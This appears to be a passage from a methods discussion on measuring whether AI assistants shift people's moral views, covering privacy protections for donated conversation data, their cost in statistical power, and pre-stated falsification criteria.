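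Privacy protection makes results less accurate, and how much depends on the method. Differential privacy adds random noise to totals so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. Noise of about 14 either way hardly affects a count like Sharma and colleagues' 7,883, but makes a count of 20 nearly useless. Protecting each person's record individually reduces accuracy more. If software flipped a quarter of the yes-or-no labels at random before they left a donor's computer, the difference between two groups would be halved, and the study would need four times as many people.

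Researchers could also send donors a program that labels conversations on their own computers, so that only the labels are shared. If the program had 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, measured differences would shrink by a quarter and the study would need about 1.8 times as many people. Nobody could check the labels, though, unless some donors also let a person read their conversations. Removing names gives donors only limited protection, because personal details can still be inferred from what remains. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines this problem. Letting donors delete what they don't want to share causes the loss that is hardest to correct. If they delete conversations about affairs and betrayals, a larger sample will lack them too.

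Before the launch, the researchers should state which results would count against the hypothesis that assistants are shifting a population's moral views. The clearest would be no change in the views of people who asked, despite a 30-point change in the advice. With 650 of these people in each group, the margin of error would be about 4 points, so this result would rule out more than about 14% of them following the advice. Ruling out more than about 3% would take about 11,500 per group. It would also count against the hypothesis if users' views changed just as much on cases where the advice had stayed the same, because something else would then be changing them. An unchanged national average would be much weaker evidence, since inconsistent advice could leave the average unchanged even if half the country asked.
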